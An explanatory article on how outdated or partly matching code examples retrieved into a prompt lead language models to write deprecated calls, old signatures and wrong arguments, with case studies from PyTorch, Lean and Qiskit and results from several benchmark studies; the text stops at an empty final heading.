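# How outdated and partly matching examples mislead retrieval-augmented code generation

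## How retrieval puts code examples into a prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds text or code related to a request and adds it to a language model's prompt before the model answers. Programmers use it when they want a model to write code for a software library that changed after the model's training, or for one so little used that the training data held few examples of it. The model can then draw on the retrieved text as well as on what it learned in training. But if a retrieved example comes from an older version of the library, or shows a task that only resembles the one requested, the model may copy a function name, an argument or a piece of syntax into code that crashes or returns a wrong result.

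On the whole, retrieval helps. In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four language models on four less common Python libraries, with and without retrieved documentation. With the five best-scoring documents in the prompt, the average pass rate (the share of tasks for which the generated code gives the required result) rose by 83% to 220% in relative terms, depending on the library. The largest gain was on Polars, a data analysis library, where the average rose from about 18% to 59%. One of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved about 45% of tasks only with retrieval and about 4% only without it. Gains in real projects are likely to be smaller, because Chen and colleagues built the tasks from examples that were in the stored documents.

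### From the store to the generated code

Retrieval begins with a store of documentation pages, code files or both. Developers usually split long documents into pieces and index each piece so that a program can search them quickly. Chen and colleagues built a store in which each item documented one function in a library's API (application programming interface), the set of functions that the library offers to other programs, with the rules for calling them. Each item contained a description of the function, a list of its parameters and a code example.

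Then a request comes in. It may be a sentence in English or a half-written program. The retriever, the component that searches the store, computes a similarity score between the request and every stored item, sorts the items by score and keeps the highest. Chen and colleagues write this as

Retriever(D, q, k) = top(sorted(D, sim(q, ·)), k)

where D is the set of stored documents, q is the request, sim(q, ·) is the score of each document against the request, and k is a number that the system's builder chooses. The k highest-scoring documents are the top-k. The formula has no minimum score in it. With k set to 5, five documents go into the prompt even if the store holds nothing of use.

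The function sim has two common forms. The first is word matching, usually with a formula called BM25, which adds up a contribution from each word that the request and the document share. A rare word such as "lstsq" adds more than a common one such as "return", and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. BM25 also lowers the scores of long documents, since they would contain more of the request's words by chance. It ignores word order.

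The alternative is to compare embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. One of the embedding models that Chen and colleagues tried produces 3,072 numbers per text. The retriever then typically takes the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

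Here q and d are the vectors of the request and the document. The numerator is their dot product, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Embeddings can connect "least squares" with "linear regression", which share no words and so score zero under BM25.

Word matching can find code examples more reliably than embeddings. In Chen and colleagues' tests, when the documents included code examples, the word-matching method BM25 placed the right document in the top five for 72% to 94% of the tasks, against 21% to 72% for the better of two embedding models. The set-up favoured word matching, since the requests shared whole lines with the stored examples. The example code itself accounts for much of what a retriever matches on. When Chen and colleagues deleted the examples from the documents, none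 of the three retrievers found the right document for more than a third of the tasks.

The last step before generation is to assemble the prompt. Chen and colleagues put the numbered retrieved documents first, then an instruction to use them to complete the problem, the unfinished code, and the output that the finished code should produce. The model generates its answer from all of this text, and its weights, the numbers fixed by training, don't change. Example code also has a large influence at this stage. Even when Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B the right document directly, deleting the example from it lowered the pass rates, which had ranged from 79% to 90% across libraries, to between 56% and 84%.

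### How libraries change

A call works only if it matches the function's signature, which consists of the function's name and the number, order, names and types of its arguments. Library developers often change signatures, mostly for good reasons. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) mentions improving readability, removing redundancy, and fixing bad coding practices and functional bugs.

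PyTorch, a popular deep learning library, supplies cases of most kinds. Its developers removed ten older linear algebra functions in version 1.2 and pointed users to replacements, such as solve for gesv, in PyTorch's release notes for that version. Changes to arguments are often smaller and easier to miss. The later notes from PyTorch include these:

- In version 1.10, the optional arguments of gradcheck, a function for checking gradients, became keyword-only. A caller must now write eps=1e-6 where a bare 1e-6 used to do.
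- In version 1.11, the steps argument of linspace, which generates evenly spaced numbers, became compulsory. Until then it had defaulted to 100.
- In version 1.12, the developers renamed one argument of scatter_reduce from input to src, dropped another called output_size and added a third called include_self.

Sometimes a function's behaviour changes but its signature doesn't. Since PyTorch 1.13, torch.floor_divide has rounded down instead of towards zero. Old code that calls it still runs, but dividing −3 by 2 now gives −2 instead of −1.

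Developers usually deprecate a function before removing it. The function remains available, but they discourage its use and usually plan to remove it in a later version. Until then, the old call and the new one both work, and many programmers never switch. Wang and colleagues cite a study by McDonnell and colleagues, which found that only 22% of outdated API uses are eventually upgraded. Wang and colleagues also searched public Python code for 145 pairs of a deprecated function and its replacement, and collected 9,022 pieces of code that used the deprecated function and 19,103 that used the replacement. The search was not designed to measure how common old calls are in general, but it suggests that a store built from public code will hold plenty of both.

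### One function under three names

The running example is PyTorch's least-squares function, chosen because its name, argument order and return values have all changed. Given a matrix A, usually with more rows than columns, and a matrix B with the same number of rows, the function finds the matrix X that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between AX and B.

The function was originally called torch.gels. PyTorch's developers renamed it torch.lstsq in version 1.2, released in August 2019. They kept the old name as an alias with a deprecation warning (PyTorch, *Rename gels to lstsq*), then removed the alias in version 1.3 (PyTorch, *torch 1.3.0* release notes). Version 1.9, released in June 2021, added torch.linalg.lstsq, and its release notes list torch.lstsq as deprecated. The developers removed torch.lstsq in version 1.13.

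The old and new calls look much alike:

```python
# torch.lstsq: versions 1.2 to 1.12
X = torch.lstsq(B, A).solution[:A.size(1)]

# torch.linalg.lstsq: version 1.9 onwards
X = torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B).solution
```

The old call, *torch.lstsq*, takes B first, while the new one, *torch.linalg.lstsq*, takes A first. According to PyTorch's documentation, the old function returns two values: the solution and the details of a QR factorisation, an intermediate step of the computation. The new function returns four: the solution, the residuals (the squared errors that remain), the rank of A and its singular values.

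Even the contents of the field called solution have changed. When A has m rows and n columns, with m larger than n, the new function returns a solution with n rows, which is the answer. The old one returned m rows, of which only the first n were the answer, so the old call ends by cutting off the rest. In the worked example on the old page, A is 5 by 3 and B is 5 by 2, and the top three of the result's five rows are the answer. The bottom two entries of the first column are 10.9635 and 8.9332, whose squares add up to 200, the total squared error for that column.

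People found this layout confusing too. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Question about the result dimension of torch.gels*, a user asked why the result had five rows when the equation called for three. The deprecation warning on the old page also wrongly places the residuals in the last columns, while the worked example has them in the last rows.

Whether a given call works therefore depends on the installed version:

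| PyTorch version | torch.gels(B, A) | torch.lstsq(B, A) | torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1.2 | works | does not exist yet | does not exist yet |
| 1.2 | works, with a warning | works | does not exist yet |
| 1.3 to 1.8 | removed | works | does not exist yet |
| 1.9 to 1.12 | removed | works, with a warning | works |
| 1.13 onwards | removed | removed | works |

A code example can be newer or older than the installed library. In *Torch.lstsq didn't work*, another forum thread, a user got an error because the installed PyTorch was older than the function. Most of the trouble with retrieval comes from examples that are older than the library.

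How much harm an old example does depends on how much of it the model copies. If the model reproduces the whole old call in a project that uses PyTorch 2.6, the code fails with an error that is easy to fix. In that version's source file *_linalg_utils.py*, torch.lstsq is only a stub that raises an error, and the error message includes the replacement and a warning that the arguments are reversed. A half-updated call is worse, because if the model uses the new name with the old order, torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A), the code can run without an error. A and B have the same number of rows, so the function accepts them in either order, but it now solves the reverse problem and looks for the matrix that turns B into an approximation of A. With the matrices of the worked example, the result is 2 by 3 instead of 3 by 2, which later code may or may not catch. When A and B also have the same number of columns,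 the wrong result has the same shape as the right one.

### Outdated examples and partial matches

Suppose a programmer working with PyTorch 2.6 asks for a least-squares fit, and the store still contains the documentation for version 1.8. The 1.8 page has the same worked example as the later one, but no warning, because it predates the deprecation. This is an outdated example: it was correct for an earlier version of the library but is not correct for the target version, which is the version the new code has to run on. It covers exactly what the programmer asked about and would have been the ideal document to retrieve in 2021.

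A partial match is correct and may be up to date, but it solves a different task or shows a different use of the function. One example would be code that uses torch.linalg.solve, which also solves equations of the form AX = B but needs a square A, so it fails on a matrix with five rows and three columns.

Closer matches can also cause errors. One example on the current torch.linalg.lstsq page passes driver='gelsd' to obtain the singular values. This is valid for data in ordinary memory, but 'gels' is the only valid driver for data on an Nvidia graphics card. A model that copies the line into code for such a card therefore produces a broken call, even though the page is current, official and accurate.

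Chen and colleagues found an example of a partial match in a task using the Polars library. The task needed the function starts_with, and the retriever returned the right document along with four others, including the one for ends_with. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B used ends_with, but it solved the task when given only the document for starts_with.

Similarity scores are little help against outdated or partly matching examples. A high score is evidence that a document is on the right subject, which an outdated example always is and a partial match usually is. BM25 compares words and ignores their order, so the old and new least-squares calls differ mainly by the extra word "linalg", and the reversal of A and B doesn't affect the score. An embedding mostly reflects a text's subject, which is the same for torch.gels, torch.lstsq and torch.linalg.lstsq. Neither method checks which version is installed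 or runs the code to see whether it does the job.

A version label is enough to identify an outdated example, if someone attached one when adding the example to the store. Whether an example fits depends on the request, so a label like this can't identify a partial match.

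## What outdated examples do to function names, signatures and syntax

When a model writes an outdated call, it may have copied the call from an example in the prompt or learned it in training. The output alone rarely shows which. For instance, PyTorch's old least-squares function, torch.lstsq, appears in both old documentation that a retriever might return and the public code that models learn from. To show that retrieval caused the error, researchers have to run the same task with and without the old example, and ideally also with a current example in its place.

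Researchers have studied how outdated examples affect signatures. There is also plenty of evidence that models write obsolete function names and old syntax, but most of it suggests the cause is training or old code already in the file.

### An old signature in the prompt

In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 17 signature changes from the histories of five Python libraries: click, flask, httpx, requests and rich. Each change came from a single commit, and the old and current definitions were the function just before and just after that commit. Thirteen changes affected one argument, and the other four affected two or three.

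The model's task was to complete a wrapper, a short function that only calls the changed function. Weng and colleagues ran every task five times, with different retrieved code in the prompt:

- the current definition only
- the old definition only
- no retrieved code
- both definitions, with the current one first
- both definitions, with the old one first

Nothing in the prompt indicated which definition was current. In a preliminary run, the snippet labels contained words that hinted at each snippet's age, so Weng and colleagues replaced the labels with neutral ones such as "ctx-sig-001-a" and reran the whole experiment.

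They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model specialised in code, and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. They didn't run the generated code. Instead, they wrote text patterns for the old call and the current call in each task, and checked which of them the output matched. With one definition or none in the prompt, the 17 tasks came out as follows:

| Retrieved code | Model | Old call | Current call | Neither |
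|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current definition | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Current definition | gpt-4.1-mini | 0 | 15 | 2 |
| Old definition | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Old definition | gpt-4.1-mini | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| None | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| None | gpt-4.1-mini | 0 | 1 | 16 |

Without retrieval, neither model wrote any old calls, so the 15 and 13 old calls came from the retrieved definitions, not from training. The models nearly always wrote something that matched neither version instead. Each solved only one task, a call to Session.get in requests, a common function that it had probably learned in training.

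The models wrote hardly fewer correct calls with the old definition than with no definition. One model got none right with it and the other got one, while each got one right without it. But the old definition changed the type of error. Instead of guessing, the models wrote a call that had been correct one commit earlier, which a reviewer may find harder to spot than an invented one.

These rates don't show that the models chose badly, because a careful programmer with the same information would have written the same call. In the example prompt that Weng and colleagues print, the instruction is to call the function shown in the retrieved context, and the only version shown is the old one. Weng and colleagues describe the condition as an upper bound on this kind of failure.

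They also argue that the models weren't merely copying, because they wrote no old calls when the retrieved definition was current, but this doesn't rule out copying. A model that copied any signature it saw would write the current call from the current definition and the old call from the old one, which is very nearly what happened.

### Missing and leftover arguments

Weng and colleagues sorted the 28 old calls by type. In 22 of them, the model left out an argument that the function had gained. For example, the function chop_cells from rich went from two arguments to three, but the model called it with two. In five, the model kept an argument that the function had lost. In the remaining case, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote its own copy of an old function, _tempfilepager, and used that.

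The 22 to 5 split probably has more to do with the libraries than with the models, because a call copied from an outdated example has too few arguments if the library's developers have since added some, and too many if they have removed some.

One of the leftover arguments was in a call to _nullpager, a function in click that prints plain text. In outline, with the type annotations left out, the task looked like this:

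```python
# Retrieved definition, from the older commit
def _nullpager(stream, generator, color): ...

# The wrapper to complete
def invoke_target(stream, color, generator):
    ...

# Call that fits the retrieved definition
_nullpager(stream, generator, color)

# Call that fits the current definition
_nullpager(stream, color)
```

The current function takes two arguments, so the old call raises an error when Python reaches it. A call that leaves out a newly required argument fails too. But if the developers gave the new argument a default value, the old call still runs, using a default that may not suit the task. Pattern matching can't distinguish these cases, so the experiment measured how often the models used the old signature, not how often the program would have broken.

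Pattern matching can also miss calls that it should count. When the prompt contained only the old definition of one httpx function, neither model's output counted as an old call. Weng and colleagues suspect that their patterns were too strict, for example because the model had passed an argument by name.

### When both versions are in the prompt

Adding the current definition to the prompt removed most of the old calls. With both definitions present, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B used the old call in 4 of 17 tasks (23.5%) and gpt-4.1-mini in 5 (29.4%), whichever definition came first. For gpt-4.1-mini, these were the same five tasks in both orders. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, only two of the four tasks were the same, so order may have affected some individual tasks without changing the total.

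It isn't clear how the models told the two definitions apart. Neither was labelled as current, and a model choosing at random would have used the old call about half the time. The wrapper's parameters may have been a clue. In the _nullpager task they are stream, color and generator, which are enough for either call. If the other wrappers also have enough parameters for both calls, then whenever a function had gained an argument, the wrapper included a parameter that only the current call could use. In _nullpager, only the old call uses all three parameters, and this is one of the two tasks in which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote the old call in both orders. That is thin evidence, but if this explanation is right, models would do worse in ordinary code that contains no such clue.

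Either way, an old definition did far more damage when it was the only one in the prompt. Getting the current definition into the top-k therefore matters more than ranking it above the old one. Even with the current definition in the prompt, around a quarter of the calls were still outdated.

The wording of the request also affects how much retrieved code misleads a model. Weng and colleagues ran two earlier pilots, one with code from the wrong version and one with code from a different library. The tasks often named the intended function, library or version, and strong models then followed the name and treated the retrieved code as optional. They give no figures for this, but it is why they left such names out of the main experiment. Real requests fall somewhere between the pilots and the main experiment. A programmer who asks for torch.linalg.lstsq by name is fairly safe from an old page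 about torch.lstsq, but someone who already knows the current name has less need of retrieval.

### How far the signature result goes

Seventeen tasks are enough to show that the effect exists but not to measure it precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the share of old calls runs from about 66% to 97% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from about 53% to 90% for gpt-4.1-mini. Still, the difference in this share between old and current definitions is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for both models in a test that compared the same tasks under the two conditions). Both models produced old calls on 12 of the 16 tasks where at least one did.

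Weng and colleagues started with 19 tasks but dropped two that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B couldn't solve even with the current definition, which is why the model has a perfect score in the first row of the table. With those two tasks included, it wrote old calls in 15 of the 19 tasks, or 79% instead of 88%.

A bigger limitation is that the experiment tested only signature changes, and every old definition was just one commit out of date. It included no renamed or removed functions, and none whose behaviour had changed while the signature stayed the same. A documentation store may hold pages that are several years old. An example that old could mislead a model more, because more has changed, or less, because it looks out of place next to modern code.

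Weng and colleagues also chose the code for the prompt themselves instead of running a retriever, so their results show what happens when the prompt contains an old definition, but not how often a real system would put one there. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, and neither could open the library's source to check the signature, as a coding agent might.

### Obsolete function names

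The most detailed evidence on function names comes from a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, who collected 28,125 public Python functions that call either a deprecated library function or its replacement. The calls were to eight libraries, including PyTorch, TensorFlow, Pandas and NumPy. They cut each Python function off just before the line with that call and asked a model to write the next line. In one case, the remaining code checked that PyTorch was at version 1.9 or later and prepared two matrices, and the missing line called torch.linalg.lstsq.

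They tested seven models, from a version of CodeGen with 350 million parameters to GPT-3.5. All of these are now several generations old, so the exact rates are of mostly historical interest. In most cases the models wrote something other than the deprecated function or its replacement, and only 9% to 23% of completions used one of the two. Wang and colleagues left the rest out when they calculated how often the models chose the deprecated function:

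deprecated usage rate = D / (D + R)

where D is the number of completions with the deprecated function and R is the number with its replacement. Over all prompts, the rate was between 25% and 38%, depending on the model. GPT-3.5 had the highest, at 37.4%.

The rate of deprecated calls depended heavily on the code before the missing line. The models used the deprecated call in 70% to 90% of the completions that counted when the original function had used it, but in only 9% to 18% when the original had used the replacement. The overall rate of 25% to 38% is an average across both groups, and it is that low partly because about two thirds of the prompts came from up-to-date functions. It is not a general rate at which models use deprecated functions, because the rate would be much higher in a project with mostly old code.

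The models mostly continued in the style of the code they were given. Wang and colleagues looked for clues that might have guided them and found that old and current functions tend to contain different variable names and function calls. On average, only about 27% of all the names in a pair of functions appeared in both. The six open models also assigned the deprecated function name a higher average probability than its replacement after old code, and a lower one after current code.

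The rate also varied by library. It was below about 20% for NumPy and scikit-learn, but between 50% and 70% for PyTorch. Wang and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to confuse two functions when the surrounding code looks the same for both. Their example is the move from torch.lstsq to torch.linalg.lstsq, which reversed the order of the two matrices, although they describe the parameters as unchanged. A model might make a similar error and write the new name with the old argument order.

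This code was the beginning of the function that the model had to continue, not an example supplied by a retriever. A retrieved example would probably have a similar effect, but the study didn't test that. It also didn't compare the same task with old and current code around it, as Weng and colleagues did with their definitions. The old functions differed from the current ones in many ways, and since all of them were public, the models may have seen some in training and recalled the next line. The study is therefore good evidence that old code is associated with old calls, but only indirect evidence that retrieving old code causes them.

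Training probably accounts for most of the 9% to 18% of deprecated calls that followed current code. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) addresses this by editing a model's weights to replace its knowledge of deprecated functions, and *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) by making a model forget them. Each task in *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) had a current function and at least one deprecated alternative that still worked. On tasks that involved moving code to another version, the best adapted model passed 50% of the time if only current functions counted as correct and 80% if deprecated ones counted too.

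### Lean 3 syntax in Lean 4 proofs

Old syntax affects a whole program, not just one call. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, is a clear example. Its users built a large library of mathematics, mathlib, in Lean 3. Work on Lean 4 began in 2021, and a stable release followed in September 2023 (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*). The two versions are incompatible, and each has its own mathlib (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023, *LeanDojo*).

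Even a one-line proof looks different:

```lean
-- Lean 3
import data.nat.basic

example (n : ℕ) : n + n = 2 * n :=
begin
  rw two_mul,
end

-- Lean 4
import Mathlib

example (n : ℕ) : n + n = 2 * n := by
  rw [two_mul]
```

Unlike Lean 3, Lean 4 doesn't use `begin` and `end` around a proof or commas after the steps, and its rewriting command `rw` needs square brackets. Many names also changed, often only in capitalization, as when `nat.divisors` became `Nat.divisors`. An automatic tool can translate much of this, but when researchers moved a set of olympiad problems to Lean 4 for *Discover and Prove* (2026), many statements didn't convert cleanly, and they had to rewrite some parts by hand.

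Models have written Lean 3 even when the prompt specified Lean 4. Gu and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini for a Lean 4 proof of the formula for the sum of the first n positive integers, and it answered in Lean 3 syntax. For *TheoremLlama* (2024), researchers addressed GPT-4 as a Lean 4 expert and gave it a theorem and its proof in English, along with the theorem's Lean 4 statement. GPT-4 wrote Lean 3 imports and put the proof between begin and end. It also changed names it could have copied from the prompt, such as Nat.divisors, which it wrote as nat.divisors. The researchers saw the same problem, less often, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemini-1.5-Pro.

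None of this involved retrieval. The Lean code in GPT-4's prompts was Lean 4, so the old syntax must have come from training. Both groups of researchers attribute it to the large amount of Lean 3 code in the training data, though Gu and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. The evidence is a few printed outputs with no error rate, so it shows that the confusion happened but not how common it was. It also shows that a model can keep using old syntax when the prompt contains the new, which is the opposite of how the two models in the signature experiment failed.

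AI systems have become much better at Lean since then, and *Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) mentions gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But Lean 4 keeps changing. Mathlib's maintainers change existing code all the time, and *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) warns that code that compiles with one version may not compile with a newer one. A "Lean 4" label therefore doesn't show whether an example is current.

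*FormalRx* (2026) generated 70,832 statements from existing datasets and Mathlib, and 80% of them compiled under Lean 4.24.0. Deprecated syntax was one of the two main causes of failure. Some statements used Complex.abs z for the absolute value of a complex number instead of the current ‖z‖, and others wrote sums with "in" instead of ∈. The Lean 4 statements in GPT-4's prompts from 2024 also contain sums with "in". They were correct then, but they would be outdated examples if a retriever returned them today.

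It is still mostly unknown whether retrieved examples like these lead models to write old syntax. The closest evidence is from Lu and colleagues, who gave models retrieved advice on shortening proofs. When they didn't filter the advice by Lean version, they found no consistent gain over no retrieval. They suggest that incompatible advice hindered the models, which is plausible, but they measured how much shorter the proofs became, not how much old syntax the proofs contained.

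### Successive versions of Qiskit

Changes to Qiskit, a Python library for programming quantum computers, affect imports, function calls and the way a program runs a quantum circuit, but not the underlying Python syntax. For instance, the module qiskit.pulse was available in version 0.43, deprecated in 1.3 and removed in 2.0.

Rasyidi and Faiz (2026), in *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, tested 17 models on these three versions, which date from April 2023, November 2024 and March 2025. They took 50 tasks from an earlier benchmark, Qiskit HumanEval, and rewrote the prompts and tests so that they weren't tied to one version. They began each prompt with the requested version, as in "Using Qiskit v1.3". Each model answered every prompt three times, producing 450 programs per model. They ran each program under all three versions, regardless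 of which one the prompt requested.

One of the 17 models, GPT-5.4 used through OpenAI's Codex tool, had no limit on the length of its output, so Rasyidi and Faiz report it separately. Among the other 16, the pass rate on the requested version ranged from 2% to 85%. These are some of the results, with the date at which each model's training data ends:

| Model | Training data ends | Qiskit 0.43 | Qiskit 1.3 | Qiskit 2.0 |
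|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2025 | 72% | 43% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 69% | 27% | 70% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2025 | 59% | 51% | 63% |
| Kimi K2 | April 2025 | 57% | 42% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 35% | 4% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | 13% | 2% | 7% |

The two Llama models unsurprisingly did badly on the newer versions, since they finished training before version 1.3 existed. But version 1.3 was the hardest target for all 16 models, even those with training data from after the release of 2.0. Rasyidi and Faiz suggest that the right calls are hard to pick because version 1.3 falls between an older and a newer style, and that some models had seen little code for it.

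The scoring may be another reason, because a program that ran correctly but triggered a deprecation warning did not count as a pass. Warnings should be especially common in version 1.3, where much of what 2.0 later removed was still available but deprecated. The rule makes a large difference for the stronger models. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 485 of its 1,350 runs, and 284 of those failures were deprecation warnings. If they had counted as passes, its success rate over all runs would have risen from 64% to 85%. Weaker models more often produced code that didn't run. Of Llama 4 Scout's 1,256 failures, 901 were import errors, which usually means that the code tried to import a module or function that the installed version didn't have.

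Running every program under every version also gives a rough idea of what happens when someone reuses an old example unchanged. GPT-5.4's programs for version 0.43 passed 69% of the time on that version but 25% on 1.3. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rate fell from 72% to 42%. Some of the added failures will again be due to warnings. However, the tests could also pass incorrect programs, because they checked that a program ran and returned the right kind of result but not that it built the right quantum circuit.

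The prompts for these programs contained no documentation or retrieved code, so the old imports and calls came from training. The benchmark is therefore not evidence that retrieval causes such errors, but it does show that including a version number in the request is often not enough to get code for that version. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik et al., 2026) cites a similar result from GitChameleon 2.0, another test of version-specific code, on which leading models succeeded only 48% to 51% of the time. To use a version number, a model has to know which functions belong to that version, whereas in the pilots by Weng and colleagues the request often named the function itself.

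At a later stage of the Qiskit benchmark, Rasyidi and Faiz did give the models documentation. When a program worked on the requested version but failed on a newer one, the model received the program, the error and a hand-prepared summary of what had changed between the versions, and had one attempt to repair the code. This wasn't retrieval either, but the summaries resemble what a retriever would ideally supply. The 16 models repaired between 19% and 59% of the programs. They succeeded in 48% to 100% of repairs for version 2.0, but in at most 33% for version 1.3. The models often failed to produce code that ran on 1.3 without an error or a warning, even with notes on the right version in the prompt.

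## Current examples that show a different use of the function

An example that shows the right function can still mislead a model if the task needs different arguments. This is hard to avoid, since many documentation pages contain only one example. Chen and colleagues' main experiment on API documentation suggested that examples are the most valuable part of a document. Their follow-up tested examples with different arguments from those the task needed, and it suggested that some models do better without them. The two results are consistent, given how the tasks were made.

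### How documentation examples became test tasks

The study covered 1,017 functions from four Python libraries: 330 each from Polars and Ibis, 119 from GeoPandas and 238 from Ivy. Polars and GeoPandas handle tables of data, Ibis provides one interface to many databases, and Ivy does the same for machine learning libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. Chen and colleagues wanted libraries that models would have learned little about, so they chose ones imported by fewer than 100,000 Python files on GitHub, compared with 5.5 million for PyTorch.

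Each function had one task, built from an example in its documentation. The model received only the lines before the function call, along with the result of running the original example, and had to supply the call. In the task for ivy.add, the code sets up the arrays [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6], the expected output is [5, 7, 9], and the missing call is ivy.add(x, y). An answer passed if it gave the same output as the original example.

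Each model attempted the tasks with no documentation, with the five documents that BM25 ranked highest, and with only the document for the right function. These are the pass rates for Ibis:

| Model | No document | Top five documents | Right document only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23% | 67% | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 63% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 5% | 45% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22% | 54% | 63% |

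The stored documents contained the examples that the tasks came from, so a model could pass by copying the missing line. Chen and colleagues chose this set-up to find the upper limit of what retrieval can do.

Even so, the two weaker models failed more than a third of the Ibis tasks when the answer was in the prompt. The models had particular trouble with functions that have many parameters. None could use Polars' ewm_std, which has eight. The example set the parameter com, as the task required, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B set a different one.

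### When the example differs from the task

For the follow-up, Chen and colleagues needed functions with at least two examples, one for the task and another for the document. Only Ivy had more than 100 such functions. They took 133 of them and, for each, stored an example in its document whose output differed from the task's. BM25 found the right document much less often than before, so they gave that document to the models directly.

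They also added a fifth model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (R1-Qwen-32B for short), a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The pass rates were:

| Model | No document | Full document | Example deleted | Example only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.6% | 83.5% | 84.2% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.6% | 78.9% | 82.7% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6% | 69.2% | 79.7% | 61.7% |
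| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44.4% | 66.2% | 78.2% | 62.4% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 57.9% | 85.0% | 83.5% | 74.4% |

Deleting the example helped the two weaker models most. Out of 133 tasks, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite solved 14 more without the example and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 16 more, while GPT-4o-mini solved five more and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only one more. Chen and colleagues examined the failures and found that models often missed the difference between the example and the task, and copied the wrong usage.

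Only R1-Qwen-32B did better with the example, and its gain of two tasks could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues also read the model's reasoning and saw it adapting the example to the task. That makes the result more believable, though it doesn't show how much reasoning helps.

With only a mismatched example, every model solved at least 22 more tasks than with no document, presumably because the example shows the function's name and roughly how to call it. The example did harm only when the model also had a description and a parameter list, which were a better guide on their own.

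### Why deleting examples did so much damage elsewhere

In the main experiment, deleting the examples from the documents lowered pass rates by 58% to 75% in relative terms, depending on the model. Worse retrieval accounts for part of this drop, but pass rates also fell when the models received the right document directly. The deleted examples in the main experiment contained the answer, while those in the follow-up answered a different question.

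Later work from the same research group shows how large this difference can be. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?*, tested models on 362 programming puzzles from LeetCode. Adding a puzzle's own solution to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass rate in Python from 38% to 86%. With solutions to five similar puzzles instead, the rate was between 31% and 37%, depending on how the retriever chose them. For GPT-4o-mini, a puzzle's own solution raised the rate from 40% to 78%, while similar solutions left it at 40% to 41%.

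Solving a LeetCode puzzle mostly takes an idea, not an unfamiliar function, so a solution to another puzzle helps little. But an example of an unfamiliar function can help even if it solves a different task. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with functions that were new or had changed in recent versions of Python libraries. For each model, it kept only the tasks that the model failed three times without documentation.

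Liu and colleagues faced the same problem as Chen and colleagues, because they had used the documentation examples to generate the tasks. They therefore had a model write fresh examples, which had played no part in making or selecting the tasks, and ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B again on 1,617 tasks:

| Information in the prompt | Original examples | Fresh examples |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 67.8% | 61.0% |
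| Examples and signature | 69.6% | 65.4% |

The pass rate was 44.5% with only the signature and the parameter descriptions. Overlap between the examples and the tasks had inflated the benefit of examples, but most of the benefit remained without the overlap.

This seems to conflict with the Ivy result. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lost 12 percentage points on Ivy when the document included a mismatched example, but here it gained about 21 from fresh examples. One reason is probably that the model's training covered more of what the Ivy tasks required. Many Ivy functions mirror functions in PyTorch and TensorFlow, so a model trained on code that uses those libraries can often use the Ivy functions correctly with only a description. Without any documentation, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 44% of the Ivy tasks but under 1% of the tasks in the main run of NovelAPIBench.

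Chen and colleagues supplied one example per function, chosen to give a different result from the one the task required, while Liu and colleagues supplied about 2.5 per function and didn't select them for differing from the task. In 68% of Liu and colleagues' tasks, at least one current example used exactly the same set of named arguments as the correct call.

Examples were less useful when a function's signature had changed. On the 287 such tasks, fresh examples alone scored 8 points lower than the signature and parameter descriptions alone, and adding the signature to the examples gained 15 points. A few examples may not include the changed argument, which the model often leaves out, as the experiments on outdated signatures showed.

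Whether specifications or solved examples help more also varies between libraries. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two recent Python libraries, ndonnx and numba-cuda, giving them either the exact specification of every function the task needed or four similar tasks with their solutions. With one attempt, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did better with specifications on ndonnx (53% against 42%) but better with solved tasks on numba-cuda (31% against 25%). With five attempts, specifications led on both. The comparison is biased towards specifications, because the model was always given the right ones, while a retriever had to find the solved tasks.

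### A copied argument value

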